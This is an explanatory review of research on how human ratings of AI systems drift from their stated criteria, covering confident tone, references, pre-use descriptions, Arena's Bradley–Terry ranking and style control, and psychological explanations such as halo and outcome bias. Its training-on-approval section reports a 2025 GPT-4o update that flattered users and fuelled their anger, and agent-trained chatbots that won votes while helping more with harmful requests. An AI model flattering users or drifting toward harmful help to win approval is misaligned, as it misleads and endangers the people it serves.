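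These workers were given no criterion, so they could not go beyond one. Their scores still matter to anyone who treats an overall score as a measure of accuracy. The small weight for factual errors is probably an underestimate, because the calculation used the first group's error marks, and workers like these overlook many mistakes. The four kinds of error with no weight were also the rarest, so the result doesn't mean people are indifferent to, say, harmful content.

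In the experiment on tone, the overall score had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive a response sounded to a separate group of raters. Hosking and colleagues caution that a confident tone may raise the score, or good answers may come across as confident. The hidden instructions provide some evidence that tone affects the score, because the cautious style received the lowest quality scores and the confident style scored slightly above normal. But models also refused 24% of requests when told to be cautious, compared with 3.5% normally, and people may simply have disliked getting no answer.

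### References and explanations

More recent evidence concerns features that make an answer look well supported. In *Plausibility as Failure*, a small 2025 study, evaluators valued dense answers with many references. Three members of a research team at the University of Aveiro rated answers to 23 questions from four chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. Two colleagues then rated the same answers and looked for patterns in the evaluators' scores and comments.

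In one round, the team asked about bus passengers' rights after a delay. Gemini answered in 1,551 words and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, in 386. The analysts thought the extra length and many references gave an illusion of validity, which evaluators did not always notice. On a question about which public health problem had marred the 2024 Olympics, an evaluator complained that the chatbot named only one. The evaluators also mixed up their criteria, for example by treating an answer's depth as part of its correctness.

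The study suggests what to test but doesn't test it well, because nobody varied the length or the number of references while keeping the rest of an answer the same. The evaluators also disagreed a good deal. When a chatbot planned a train journey, one gave it the lowest score for relevance, another the middle score and the third the highest. They sometimes marked down correct answers that had credible sources. They also had to assess the quality of the sources, so an evaluator who counts references without opening them is applying that criterion badly rather than bringing in something it excludes.

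A controlled experiment suggests that references can also make raters more critical. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) compared chatbot statements about data when the statements came with citations, computer code or no explanation. Citations and code tended to make correct statements seem more accurate. But people rated incorrect statements least accurate when they came with citations and most accurate when they came with no explanation. Perhaps the citations made the mistakes easier to spot. If so, raters give undeserved credit for references mainly when they don't or can't follow them.

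Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations sway people who can't check an answer. They showed high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model released in 2025. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus each time they were right, so they had good reason to consider only correctness.

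Participants who saw no explanation accepted 60.4% of the correct answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Those who could also read the model's reasoning accepted 75.0% and 54.0%, and those given an explanation that argued for the answer accepted 74.0% and 58.0%. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their results support only part of that, since nearly all the increase in acceptance was for correct answers. Each group had 25 people who each saw four wrong answers, so the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% amounts to about four judgments. Participants seem to have made some use of the evidence an explanation contains about whether an answer is right.

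### Keeping to the criterion

People can sometimes judge a system's accuracy separately from how they feel about it. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, some true and some deliberately false. Most participants also saw the system refuse two or four of their 18 questions. These participants disliked the refusals, rating unexplained ones about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction, lower than false answers. Yet they rated the accuracy of the remaining answers about the same as people who had seen no refusals.

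So annoyance with the system did not noticeably affect judgments of accuracy. Two effects may have cancelled out, because a system that sometimes declines to answer may also seem more careful when it does answer. The experiment also tested a milder influence than a confident tone, since the refusals were to other questions and didn't change the answers people were rating.

Raters may be less strict when they give a whole text a single label. Research on summaries usually counts a summary as faithful only if the source supports every sentence. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether human labels follow this rule. Five language models judged each sentence in four existing collections of summaries, and the researchers compared these judgments with the single label that people had given each summary. In two collections, the labels matched the average of the sentence judgments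 better than they matched the strict rule for all five models. In the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

Many summaries that people had labelled faithful did contain errors. In a sample of these summaries where all five models flagged the same sentence, a human reviewer agreed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences had no support in the source. But the labels don't show whether raters missed a bad sentence or noticed it and let it pass. Some raters may also not have been told the strict rule, because the collections combine labels from different rating schemes and convert them to a yes or no afterwards.

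### Credit for text, blame for the detector

Müller's raters marked the person detector down for danger. With text, off-task factors more often raised scores or hid a fault, as happened with the confident errors. The overall scores show a similar difference. Müller's raters scored whole sequences lower than the average of their images, as if a few bad images outweighed the rest, whereas the people who labelled summaries seem to have let good sentences make up for a bad one. The distractors are an exception, because raters also marked irrelevant answers down for accuracy.

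The direction matters because a developer is likely to look for the reason behind a surprisingly low score but not a surprisingly high one. Hosking and colleagues also found tentative evidence that training on ratings reinforces such credit. Llama 2, a Meta model trained intensively on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

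These findings support the general idea that ratings respond to things the criterion excludes, but they are weaker evidence of task shift. Avoiding collisions is a sensible wider task for a train, but stating a mistake confidently doesn't help with any sensible task. The Aveiro evaluators' wish for fuller answers is closer to task shift. They may have been judging whether the chatbot would make a good assistant, and a good assistant sometimes mentions a second public health problem when asked for one.

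## Do user ratings and public votes measure the model alone?

Most of the raters discussed so far had a specific criterion, such as detection or factual accuracy. In customer surveys and on public leaderboards, raters usually judge something broader, like how useful a chatbot was or which of two answers is better. Their ratings are weaker evidence for Müller's conjecture, because nobody told them to ignore anything. But people often read these ratings as a measure of what a model can do, so it matters what else affects them.

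### Telling people what to expect

People may judge a chatbot partly by what they have heard about it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* describes an experiment in which the researchers misled some participants about the model they were using. They recruited 162 people in the United States and gave each one of six models, three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4). Before starting work, participants saw a page that gave a model's name, release year, and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity.

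A third of the participants saw the page for the model they actually had. Another third saw the page for a stronger model from the same company, and the rest saw the page for a weaker model. Someone in the last group might read about GPT-3.5 and then work with GPT-5.

Everyone then spent at least five minutes on each of three tasks with their model: recreating a target picture, writing a message applying for a sales job, and making up funny phrases from sets of initials. The best result in each task earned a $10 bonus. Participants rated the model before and after the session, scoring its intelligence from 1 to 7 and its usefulness and ease of use from 1 to 5.

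Before use, the average intelligence rating was 5.46 in the oversold group, 5.33 in the accurately informed group and 4.79 in the undersold group. For usefulness and ease of use, the averages were 4.21, 4.05 and 3.96. The oversold group did not differ significantly from the accurately informed group on either scale, but the undersold group rated intelligence significantly lower.

The quality of people's work depended on the model they actually used. GPT-5 scored all the submissions, and each step up to a stronger model raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step in how the model was described, from undersold to accurate to oversold, was associated with a change of only 0.14 standard deviations, which was not significant. The picture task contributed little to the difference between models because the same image generator made every picture.

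After the session, the undersold group raised its ratings and the oversold group lowered them. According to the researchers, the gap between the groups narrowed but did not close, so users were still rating how the product had been pitched to them rather than the product itself.

### How much of the gap remained?

The paper does not report the size of the gap after the session. It gives each group's average ratings before the session and graphs of how much those ratings changed, but no group averages afterwards and no test of whether the groups still differed.

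The order of events is also unclear, and the main finding depends on it. According to most of the paper, participants read the description before giving their first ratings, but the account of the procedure puts the ratings first. If that account were right, the description could not have caused the difference in those ratings. The account is probably a mistake, because a gap in perceived intelligence as large as the one between the oversold and undersold groups would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0009).

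Another difficulty is that the groups used different mixes of models. Nobody can oversell the strongest model in a family or undersell the weakest, so two thirds of the oversold participants worked with one of the two weakest models, and two thirds of the undersold participants with one of the two strongest. The undersold group may have raised its ratings simply because people noticed that their model was good. However, when the researchers accounted for model quality in one analysis, a bigger mismatch between description and model still went with a bigger change in ratings.

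The unequal models could also make the result more impressive, if the oversold group still gave higher ratings at the end despite having worse models on average. Group averages from after the session would show whether it did.

The same problem affects a finding about how people worked. In the task with initials, participants whose model had been oversold sent more and shorter messages, while those whose model had been undersold more often built on its suggestions. The researchers attribute this to the descriptions, but someone with a weak model also has more reason to keep asking for another attempt.

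### Why impressions changed

The researchers found no significant correlation between the quality of the work and the change in each person's ratings (−0.01 for usefulness and ease of use, 0.11 for intelligence). The change was much more strongly correlated with whether the model had met the person's expectations (0.47 and 0.50, respectively) and with a gain in the person's confidence in working with the model (0.47 and 0.36).

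These figures do not show that people ignored quality. A change score measures how far an opinion moved, not where it ended up. Suppose one person expects a strong model to deserve a 6, gets excellent help and gives it a 6. Another expects a weak model to deserve a 3, gets poor help and gives it a 3. Both final ratings match the quality of the help, but neither person's opinion changed, so quality would not predict the change. A direct test would check how the final ratings varied with the model people used and the description they read.

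The link with expectations is also close to circular. Someone who says that a model exceeded their expectations means that it was better than they had thought, and a rise in their rating means much the same. The researchers point out that they asked the two questions at different times and on different scales, but both answers are still one person's report of the same experience.

Noise in the quality scores may have hidden a real relationship too. When three people scored a sample of the submissions, their scores had an average correlation of only 0.298 with one another. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.301 with the average of the three, and at just 0.156 for the phrases made from initials, where scoring depended largely on how funny they were. The quality scores were still good enough to tell the stronger models from the weaker ones.

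The experiment is therefore better evidence about expectations than about final ratings. Other research supports its finding about expectations. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* states that what people learn about a system beforehand affects how readily they accept it, citing *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019), which examined ways of adjusting users' expectations. It also cites a 2026 study by Sun and colleagues in which such information raised or lowered ratings regardless of actual quality.

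The paper goes further and claims that the preference data behind public leaderboards measure "expectation management at least as much as the model itself". This is hard to support for Arena, the best-known leaderboard, because voters learn the two models' names only after voting. A voter who doesn't know that an answer came from GPT-5 cannot hold it to the standard they expect of GPT-5. They may expect a lot or a little of chatbots in general, but those expectations apply to both answers.

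Hiding the models' names does not work perfectly, because some people recognise a model's style or ask the model who made it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site discards conversations in which the user tries to find out a model's identity. In July 2025 these accounted for less than 4% of votes.

### From votes to a ranking

Arena was first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. By mid-2026, it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes.

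To turn the votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating competitors from the results of their matches. Each chatbot has a strength. If chatbot A has strength a and chatbot B has strength b, the chance that A wins a vote is

P(A wins) = σ(a − b)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal strengths give A a 50% chance, and the chance approaches 100% as A's lead grows. A computer searches for the strengths that best fit all the votes together, so the method can rank two chatbots that have never met, as long as they have faced some of the same opponents. Arena publishes the strengths as points. A chatbot with a lead of 100 points should win about 64% of its votes against the other.

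This calculation doesn't account for why people voted as they did. If voters like long answers, a chatbot that writes long answers gets a higher strength, whether or not the extra text is any good.

### Correcting for style

In August 2024, the group that then ran the site introduced a correction called style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. It adds four terms to the formula:

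P(A wins) = σ(a − b + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄)

Each z measures how the two answers differ in one feature. The four features are length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each c is the weight of that feature, which the computer estimates from the votes along with the strengths. If voters tend to choose longer answers, the weight for length accounts for that tendency. The strengths a and b then describe how the chatbots would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

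The differences are relative, so that

z = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

before a final rescaling that makes the features comparable. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by about 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times.

LMSYS found a weight of 0.249 for length and much smaller weights for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). According to the formula, if two chatbots were equally strong and one answer was longer by one standard deviation of the usual difference in length, the longer answer would get about 56% of the votes. This advantage is small in a single comparison, but it adds up for a chatbot whose answers are nearly always longer.

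Arena's main leaderboard has used style control by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study that used the same method to rate chatbots trained by AI agents. But the right correction seems to depend on the kind of question. Arena stopped using style control by default for its ranking of search tools in August 2025, after noticing that style affected those votes differently.

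Arena found two more influences in 2026, when it began turning some ordinary chats with one model into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each influence to the formula.

The preference for the answer on the left is the clearest off-task factor in any of these votes, because an answer's position on the screen is irrelevant even to a question as broad as "which answer is better?" The advantage for models from the same company is harder to interpret, because a model may really be better at continuing a conversation that resembles its own writing.

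In July 2026 Arena also introduced a ranking that combines votes with checks of whether the statements in each answer are true. Accuracy has a weight of 25% in this ranking, which is based on more than 2 million labelled statements. Visitors have to switch it on, as Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains. Arena would have little reason to offer this ranking if the votes already captured accuracy well.

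### Bias or good writing?

In *What Wins a Vote?*, the largest recent analysis of style in public votes, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website that works much like Arena. They measured formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. After controlling for all of these and for which models wrote the answers, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning. The same increase was associated with 8% higher odds for length and 17% for variety of vocabulary.

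Corrections of this kind can change a model's rank considerably. The table compares Arena ranks from August 2024, reported by LMSYS, with ranks on Compar:IA's public leaderboard on 27 July 2026, recorded by Zilinskas and colleagues.

| Leaderboard | Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Arena, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
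| Arena, 2024 | GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Arena, 2024 | Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Compar:IA, 2026 | GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Compar:IA, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Compar:IA, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |
| Compar:IA, 2026 | Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |

The corrected ranking may not be accurate either. It seems more plausible than the original, since few people would expect GPT-5.3 to come 47th, but it still puts Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, well above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

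Zilinskas and colleagues checked the rankings against tests that don't involve votes. For the 38 models they could match, the uncorrected ranking correlated at 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Correcting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and correcting for every feature they had measured lowered it to 0.635. Correcting for formatting also lowered the correlation with each of six specialised tests. All of those drops were small enough to be chance, and the comparison with the index left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, the two models that moved most. These results therefore don't show that correcting for style brings a ranking closer to ability, but they don't rule it out.

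Correcting for style can remove credit a model deserves if better models also present their answers better. Suppose a strong model writes long answers because it covers everything the user needs. Style control attributes part of its success to length and subtracts that part from its score. LMSYS gave a similar warning about its own method in 2024, with the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

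Some details of the French votes suggest that people liked style where it was useful. When both answers were fairly short, one standard deviation more length went with 45% higher odds of winning, but when both were long it went with only 6%. A reader gains more from an extra paragraph after a thin answer than after a full one. Bold text went with higher odds of winning in requests for advice and explanations, where it can guide the eye, but not in translations, where it has little to do. (These comparisons between tasks are rough, because a simple keyword rule sorted the requests and about a third fitted no category.)

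The advantage of bold text was 16% among votes cast after a single question but 3% among those cast after a longer conversation, while the advantage of a varied vocabulary hardly changed. This also suggests superficial judgment, as people may rely less on appearance once they have read more. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or tastes.

The effects of length and formatting on votes are also hard to separate, because long answers usually contain more lists and bold text. In Arena's figures from 2024, length had eight times the weight of lists. In the first round of voting in *RSI Arena*, lists had more weight than length (0.294 against 0.169), but in the second round length had more (0.394 against 0.222). The calculations for those rounds used only 795 and 1,096 votes, so some of the difference is noise.

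Votes alone cannot show whether people prefer an answer for its content or its presentation. Telling these apart would take an experiment in which people judge the same content presented in different ways, as in the research on untidy handwriting.

### Training on approval

A preference that barely affects one vote can strongly affect a model trained on many votes. Some votes are now also used to build automatic judges. In July 2026, Arena launched a service that ranks models with the help of reward models (AI systems that predict people's preferences), which it built on millions of its users' choices, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026).

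Huang and colleagues observed what happens when AI agents develop chatbots and get people's votes back. Ten leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each trained a chatbot from the same unfinished language model. People at a research conference and online compared the results without knowing which was which. When voters picked a winner, they chose the longer answer 72% of the time. That figure was 57% when the longer answer was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

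Next, each agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it. The researchers gave no hint that length mattered. They compared every chatbot with one that the chip maker NVIDIA had trained from the same starting point. With style control applied, eight of the ten chatbots moved closer to NVIDIA's in the votes, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. Results on standard tests barely changed, and the chatbots that gained most in the votes were not the ones that gained most on the tests.

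The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most in the votes, rising from 207 points behind NVIDIA's to 35 points behind. Its typical answer had grown from 61 tokens to 508. Users may have had good reason to want longer answers, since a fifth of the chatbot's earlier ones were shorter than 150 characters, so the gain doesn't necessarily show that the agent exploited a weakness for long answers. Other chatbots did well without writing more. One gained 98 points with answers of about the same length as before, and the one trained by GPT-6 Astra stayed near the top while cutting its typical answer from 519 tokens to 305.

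The chatbot trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points in the votes, but it also gave more help with harmful requests, and its score on a test of such help rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The votes alone would not have revealed this change. The agents' instructions had not mentioned safety. It is unclear whether training on the votes caused the change, since the agents could also use other data.

OpenAI had a similar experience with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By that Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began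 to restore the earlier version.

Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says that this feedback is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that it can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it alone, but the company's own early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

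A thumbs-up has no stated criterion, so the users who gave one did nothing wrong. OpenAI's mistake was to treat their approval as a sign that the answers were good for them. In its first statement, which a user copied to the company's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

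OpenAI's checks before the release had a related weakness. The company let a small number of users try the new version and looked at their thumbs-up rates, their choices between answers and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it, but a model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, so the result could not show whether the model had become too agreeable. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none measured sycophancy.

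Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They knew the company's written guidelines on model behaviour, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

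## Why would raters go beyond what they were told to judge?

Raters gave a person detector lower ratings when there was danger, and they missed more of chatbots' mistakes when the chatbots sounded confident. These effects may have different causes. Psychologists studied how people rate soldiers, teachers and surgeons long before anyone rated AI systems, and their work suggests several overlapping explanations. The explanations differ on whether a clearer question would solve the problem and whether we should expect raters to give extra credit as well as extra blame.

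### Answering an easier question

Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, proposed that people often respond to a hard question by answering an easier one, a process they call attribute substitution. When the quality people are supposed to judge doesn't come readily to mind but a related one does, they judge the related one and express the result on the scale for the original. In his 2002 Nobel lecture, Kahneman gives the example of someone estimating how many long-distance relationships end within a year, who might answer according to how easily they can think of couples who split up quickly.

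Kahneman also describes an experiment that he and Amos Tversky published in 1973. They wrote a sketch of an imaginary graduate student, Tom W., who was orderly, rather dull and fond of tidy systems. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group, told that the sketch came from unreliable personality tests, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them. A third estimated how many students each field had. The sketch made Tom resemble students in the smaller fields, but a careful forecaster would have mostly ignored it because it was unreliable, and chosen the large fields. The second group's rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with the first group's.

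Liu and colleagues' experiment on news summaries had a similar design, although it was not meant to test substitution. Workers who had the article gave coverage scores that closely matched the general impressions of workers who didn't have it. Judging whether a summary covers an article takes effort, but anyone can tell at once whether it reads well. The same explanation fits the confident chatbot answers, because raters notice tone immediately but have to look up facts.

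Substitution explains less about the train experiments, where raters could easily see who had no highlight. But the instructions gave no rule for how many points to deduct for a miss, so raters may have used their alarm at the scene as a guide. Kahneman similarly interprets punitive damages as jurors' outrage converted into dollars. The raters' reliance on position also fits this explanation, since they could see at a glance whether someone was on the tracks.

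According to Kahneman, people who substitute one question for another understand the original but don't notice that they have answered a different one. When they do notice, they adjust their answer or drop it. A timely reminder should therefore weaken the effect. Müller's raters heard only once, before a long session, that the AI could not judge danger.

### An overall impression that spreads

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* reports some of his figures for a judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with those for leadership, 0.64 with those for character and 0.51 with those for physique. Intelligence and physique are hardly that closely related, so the judge had probably formed a general opinion of each cadet and let it affect every score.

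But correlations can't prove this, because good qualities may really go together. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, therefore changed people's overall impression of one man and kept his other qualities the same. They showed 118 students a filmed interview with a Belgian college teacher. Half saw him act warm and respectful towards students, and half saw him act cold and distrustful. The students rated how much they would like him as a teacher on an eight-point scale, giving him an average of 5.48 when he was warm and 3.18 when he was cold.

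Most students who saw the warm interview found his physical appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold one found it irritating. About half of the first group liked his accent, but very few of the second group did. Another 34 students watched the interviews without sound and rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both, so his looks had not changed. (The silent films could not show whether his accent was harsher in the cold interview.)

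Most of the students questioned denied that liking or disliking the teacher had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold interview tended to believe the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. People can be wrong about what influenced them, which is a reason for caution about the written explanations in the train study.

Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak form of the halo effect from a strong one. In the weak form, people use their overall impression to guess at qualities they know little about. In the strong form, the impression changes how they judge qualities they can observe well, such as the teacher's face. The ratings of irrelevant chatbot answers look like the weak form, since only the qualities that take effort to check were rated lower.

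People may also make such guesses because they expect an AI that is bad at one thing to be bad at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Someone with this expectation might reasonably doubt a chatbot's facts after seeing it misunderstand a request. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, however, people disliked a chatbot's refusals but rated the accuracy of its other answers about the same.

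The halo effect is a poor explanation for why danger influenced the scores. Müller's raters gave a single score for performance, so there were no separate ratings for an overall impression to affect. A dangerous miss could have lowered their general opinion of the AI and then their score, but that doesn't explain why a dangerous miss made a worse impression than a harmless one. If the halo were strong, the bad impression should also have lowered their scores for later sequences. Researchers could check this, because Müller showed each participant the sequences in a different random order and published the ratings.

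### Judging a mistake by its consequences

People often judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students short medical cases and asked them to rate the quality of thinking behind each decision, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and extend his life expectancy by five years but that killed 8% of patients. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

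Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. In almost half of the individual comparisons, however, students gave both versions the same rating, often because they remembered their earlier answer. The outcome made no difference for one pair, about a physician who ordered a worthless test.

Judging a decision by its outcome can be sensible. If we don't know what a surgeon knew, a patient's death is some evidence that the surgeon overlooked a risk. Baron and Hershey removed this justification by telling the students all the relevant probabilities. Any remaining influence of the outcome was a bias, because the physician could not have known how the operation would end. Baron and Hershey suggest that people learn to judge decisions by results because this usually works, and then apply the habit where it isn't justified.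 A death may also draw attention to the arguments against operating, which were just as strong before the operation.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of a case. The effects were larger than in the original, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. Even people who said that outcomes should not count were influenced by them, with an effect of 0.64 standard deviations, though this estimate is imprecise (0.21 to 1.08).

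The missed people in the train study can be seen in the same way. The raters could recognise danger but the detector could not, so it was a matter of luck whether a person it missed was standing on the rails or on a platform.

The comparison isn't exact, because Müller's raters were responding to harm that might follow, whereas the students in the train study learned what had actually happened. Possible harm is also a legitimate part of judging many decisions. We would rightly blame a surgeon who didn't consider the risk of death before operating. A 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, which Baron and Hershey discuss, is closer to the train study. Her participants considered a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was worse. But Baron and Hershey point out that people asked about responsibility may judge how much punishment is fair, which can reasonably depend on the severity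 of the damage.

If raters judge a mistake by how much harm it could cause, they should give extra blame for dangerous misses but no extra credit for detecting people in danger, since a correct detection has no bad consequences. The train ratings match this pattern. The smaller deductions for harmless misses also fit, because raters could deduct something for every mistake and more when the possible harm is greater.

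The missing credit is weak evidence, however, because the scale left little room for it. Baron and Hershey compared success with failure but had no version in which the outcome was unknown, so their ratings also can't show whether failure lowered a score or success raised it.

### What the question could mean

Raters may also have understood the question more broadly than intended. Müller's raters, for example, may have thought the AI's "job" included keeping people safe. If so, the wording of the evaluation is at fault.

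In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study rating tasks that have more than one reasonable answer, a condition they call rating indeterminacy. It can arise because an item lacks context or because the instructions don't fully define the quality being rated. For example, whether a comment is toxic might depend on whether its writer was joking. Most rating forms still require raters to choose one answer.

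A single answer hides how many raters thought another was also reasonable. Suppose that 20% of raters consider a comment definitely toxic, 50% consider it definitely harmless and 30% could defend either answer. If the undecided raters split evenly, the share who answer "toxic" is

20% + (0.5 × 30%) = 35%.

But the result would also be 35% if 35% of raters were certain it was toxic and nobody was undecided. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model, the two situations can be told apart only if the instructions say what to do when several answers fit. In their experiments on 11 rating tasks with eight commercial language models, the usual method of choosing an automatic judge could pick one that performed up to 30% worse than the best choice.

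Their method applies to fixed options such as yes and no, so it doesn't directly cover Müller's slider. It also concerns answers that the instructions allow, and her instructions excluded the ability to judge danger. But her instructions left open how much each miss should lower the rating.

If raters disagreed about that cost, their scores should have varied most for dangerous misses. Müller's figures in *How Humans Evaluate AI Systems for Person Detection in Automatic Train Operation* support this only in part. In Experiment 1, the standard deviation of scores was 27.9 for close plausible misses on the tracks and 13.3 for equally close ones off the tracks. But for people in plain sight, it was 18.2 on the tracks and 18.4 off them. The large spread in the first case may therefore come from a few unusual scenes.

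If the reasonable-reading explanation is right, a sharper question will remove the effect. Experience with text ratings suggests this can be difficult. In *Human eval*, Ehud Reiter describes a workshop where researchers reported their attempts to repeat earlier evaluations. In one, raters disagreed about whether "see etchplain" was a fluent definition of "etchplain". In another, they could not agree how to count redundancies when a text repeated "low price range". One team gave raters a better definition of fluency, but it didn't help much.

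That failure doesn't refute the explanation, because fluency is hard to define and the new wording may still have allowed several readings. It would be much easier to tell raters of a person detector to deduct the same number of points for every missed person, wherever that person is.

Kahneman considers a similar objection to his theory, that people's answers reflect how they understood the question. He accepts this for some questions, such as which basketball team is likely to win, where it makes sense to think about which team is stronger. But he finds it implausible that educated people think probability means resemblance. The word "job" is closer to the basketball example, because many people would say a train detector's job is to prevent accidents.

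### Expecting an AI to see as people do

Shane Mueller (not the Müller of the train study) argues in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (2020) that people expect an AI to perceive and think much as they do, which he calls cognitive anthropomorphism. An older idea is that people treat computers socially as they treat other people. Cognitive anthropomorphism extends that idea to how people imagine a computer's mind works.

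The expectation is often wrong. Mueller gives the example of image classifiers trained on a popular set of 1,000 categories, which included more than a hundred types of dog but no general category for "dog". A classifier shown an unfamiliar dog had to name a specific breed, which made it look more knowledgeable than it was. The classifiers Mueller discusses also had trouble with objects that were rotated, partly hidden or reduced to a line drawing, which people recognise easily.

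A rater who spots a person at once may assume that a competent AI should too. If the AI misses that person, the rater suspects a serious fault and deducts more than for someone the rater nearly overlooked. Müller cites two earlier studies that support this. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found that when detection aids failed on images that people found easy, people distrusted the aids and underestimated their reliability. Heuer and Breiter (2020) found that people considered how plausible an image classifier's mistakes were when they judged its accuracy. The lower scores for obvious misses in the train study are consistent with this, although obvious misses also differed from the others in distance and timing.

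More recent evidence is mixed. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid real money to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. The more failures they had seen, the less they bid, averaging 27, 24 and 21 cents.

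People bid an average of 23 cents after the tool failed on simple diagrams and 25 cents after it failed on complex ones, a gap that could easily be chance. But on a questionnaire, people's general expectations of AI performance fell more after failures on simple diagrams. Anthis and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which people gave lower estimates of a system's accuracy when it failed on easy tasks. So easy mistakes may damage people's opinion of an AI more than their willingness to use it, and an audit that relies on ratings measures their opinion.

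Cognitive anthropomorphism explains the effect of difficulty better than the effect of danger. Even when the person was in plain sight, raters scored a miss lower if the person was on the tracks rather than the platform. Cognitive anthropomorphism can explain this only if raters also expected the AI to watch the tracks more carefully than the platform, as a human lookout would, but the instructions gave them no reason to expect that.

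### Seeing a person and a danger together

Müller suggests that raters might be unable to keep the two tasks apart. She argues that detecting a person and judging whether that person is in danger are closely connected processes rather than separate steps, so a rater would find it hard to judge detection without considering danger. She presents this as common knowledge in psychology and doesn't test it.

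Shane Mueller's review of vision research gives limited support to Müller's idea. An object's surroundings can help or hinder people in recognising it, so they do process an object and its context together to some extent. But the brain also handles what an object is and where it is along partly separate pathways, which merge later. The main cue in the train study was position relative to the tracks, which concerns where something is. The separation doesn't refute Müller's idea, since people give a rating long after the pathways have merged, but it makes the idea less obvious than she implies.

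Anyone can look at a picture and say whether a red ellipse covers a particular person, however much danger that person is in. If raters find it hard to separate danger from detection, they probably have that difficulty when deciding how well the AI performed.

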